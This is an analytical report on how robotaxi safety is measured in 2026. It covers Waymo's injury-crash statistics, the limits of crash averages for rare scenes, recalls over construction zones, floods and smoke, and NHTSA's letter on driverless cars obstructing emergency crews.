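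By June 2026, the expected number of fatal crashes had risen to about six. A count of one or two would begin to suggest that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer of them. However, Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* says that Waymo still has too few miles to report deaths separately.

Measuring the death rate precisely would take much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be measured to within 20%. Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far at its present pace, and its software will change many times before then.

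### What an average can hide

The same rule applies to strange scenes, but the relevant number is how many times the fleet meets one. A fleet must handle about 300 encounters in a row successfully to show that it mishandles fewer than 1% of scenes of a certain kind. If that kind of scene occurs once every 10 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 3 billion miles.

Cars can have a low injury rate overall and still fail every time they meet a rare kind of scene. Waymo's cars had about 183 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. Suppose one kind of scene occurs once per 10 million miles, and the cars had an injury crash every time. Those scenes would account for about 27 of the 183 crashes, and the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be 82%.

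The comparison also leaves out harm caused without contact. To match police records, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If one of its cars blocked an ambulance and the patient died, the death would not count because there was no crash. Infobae cites Koopman, who argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down edge cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

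### Closed roads, water and smoke

Recalls can reveal failures before they affect the crash rate. In 2026, Waymo recalled its cars over closed freeway construction zones and over flooded roads, and Zoox issued a recall over smoke.

In May, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities, saying it needed to fix how its cars operated around construction sites. Federal records for Phoenix contained no incident connected with freeway construction, according to *Data*. The fault would not have shown up in Waymo's comparison with human drivers either, because the comparison covers only surface streets.

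A row of cones or a sign can close a lane that is physically clear. A car could respond reliably by following an up-to-date map of closures and a rule against passing a line of cones. Causal understanding would help where the map is out of date or someone has knocked over some of the cones. A car that represents the cones as closing everything behind them would not mistake a gap in the row for an entrance, and it would not need to know why the road needs repair.

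Floodwater presents a different problem because the danger is physical but hidden. The danger depends on the water's depth, but a puddle and a flooded underpass can look alike from the front. A simple rule could stop a car wherever water covers the lane markings or a flood warning is in force. That would be enough for reliable response, though the car would sometimes stop needlessly. A car with causal grasp could avoid some of these stops, since it would represent the underpass as a place where water collects. Human-like understanding would not guarantee safety, because people who know what water does still drive into floods.

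Smoke can test a car's perception or its interpretation of what it detects. Mistaking a cloud of smoke for a solid object is a perception error that better detection could fix. If the car instead filters out the smoke and drives towards a burning building, it has discarded the information that should have changed its route. Steam from a manhole and smoke from a burning car may look much the same to a sensor, but only the smoke is a reason to turn round. To handle both reliably, the car has to respond to the source of the cloud, which is close to understanding causes.

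In all three cases, engineers can write a rule once they know about the hazard, so the recalls are poor evidence that cars need human-like understanding. They do suggest that the companies had good average results before they had dealt with ordinary hazards such as roadworks and floods.

### In the way of emergency crews

On 8 July 2026, the US regulator NHTSA published a letter to developers in which its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Stumpf, in *'Public Trust Is Earned'*, quotes him as saying that such scenes "are not rare or extreme edge cases". Morrison considered the industry's performance unacceptable.

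The letter named no companies, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). The letter attributed the incidents to a gap in the cars' performance on real roads rather than to bad luck with unusual events. NHTSA asked developers to propose solutions by the end of July, as Popa's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026) also reports. Stumpf mentions meetings by the end of the year, which may be a later step.

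Avoiding the failures in Morrison's list requires different abilities. A car that does not react to flares or flashing lights lacks a reliable response to a standard warning, and more training or a firmer rule may be enough to fix that. Keeping clear of a crew's work is harder. A fire hose lying across a street is low enough to drive over, but doing so may cut off the firefighters' water supply. The car has to treat the hose as part of the crew's work, which a check for solid obstacles will not do. Stopping may also be wrong if the car blocks the next ambulance. Understanding cause and effect would help in both cases, because the right action depends on what the crew needs and how the car's position affects that.

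Morrison wrote of a clear pattern and multiple instances, but without a rate per emergency scene, nobody can tell whether driverless cars obstruct crews more often than human drivers do. Human drivers also block ambulances, but they can usually respond to a shout or a knock on the window. First responders have had to move some of Waymo's cars themselves.

### Lower average harm or failures in clusters

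One way to read this record is that if driverless cars injure far fewer people on average, it matters little whether they understand traffic or sometimes behave foolishly. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by consistent data over millions of miles and not by "a single viral video".

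The trend so far supports him. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Waymo's figures to March and June 2026 imply about 25 injury crashes over the 50.7 million miles added between those dates, or around 0.5 per million miles. That is lower than its average of 0.67, although rounding makes the estimate rough.

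A less favourable reading is that failures in unusual scenes come in clusters, and that these clusters will grow as the fleets do. Thousands of cars share the same software, so a single incident may reveal a fault that all of them have, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. A storm, a power cut or a faulty update can affect hundreds of robotaxis at once, as in the mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan. Clustering also makes the confidence intervals less reliable, because they assume that crashes are independent.

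Clusters of crashes would have to be very large or frequent to cancel out the reduction in injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If 1% of a fleet of 4,000 cars drove into floodwater on one stormy night and each caused an injury crash, that would add 40 crashes. It would take about 21 such nights to cancel out the difference.

If the fleet were ten times as large, the same storm would cause 400 injury crashes instead of 40, but the fleet would also prevent ten times as many ordinary crashes each year. Growth alone would therefore leave the average crash rate unchanged while putting more crashes into a single night. A city's ambulances, fire crews and tow trucks would not increase at the same rate, so a storm they could handle today might overwhelm them later.

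The evidence on injuries favors the first reading. It refutes the claim that driverless cars cannot be safer overall until someone proves they understand traffic. But the original argument was about situations nobody foresaw, which crash averages barely measure.

The recalls and the NHTSA letter do not establish that argument either, because developers could have foreseen roadworks, floods and fire engines. The recalls and the letter do show that cars with low crash rates can still fail when the right action depends on what something means, even in fairly common scenes. Cars also failed in this way around school buses in Austin.

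### What the US regulator plans to require

The federal rule changes that dpa-AFX describes mostly concern equipment. NHTSA is revising its vehicle safety standards so that cars designed to operate without a human driver would no longer need a steering wheel, pedals, windscreen wipers or sun visors. None of these changes sets a test for how a car should behave at a fire or a flooded underpass.

NHTSA has come closer to a standard for driving performance in its approach to emergency scenes. It said it could hold companies to standards similar to those for human drivers who obstruct emergency crews. Like the British and UN standards, these would be based only on what a car does. The agency did not specify penalties but said it was prepared to use its enforcement powers.

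Such a standard would require better data. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Since June 2025, federal reporting rules have excluded more trivial crashes, so fewer have to be filtered out. Teoh and colleagues also want every company to report its mileage by month and place, separately for driverless and supervised operation, and to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance.

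To show how their cars handle emergency scenes, companies would have to report, in addition to mileage, how many such scenes the cars encounter and how often the cars get in the way. By the rule of three, 300 consecutive emergency scenes without interference would put the failure rate below about 1%. NHTSA does not consider these scenes rare, which suggests that a large fleet could collect that evidence fairly quickly.
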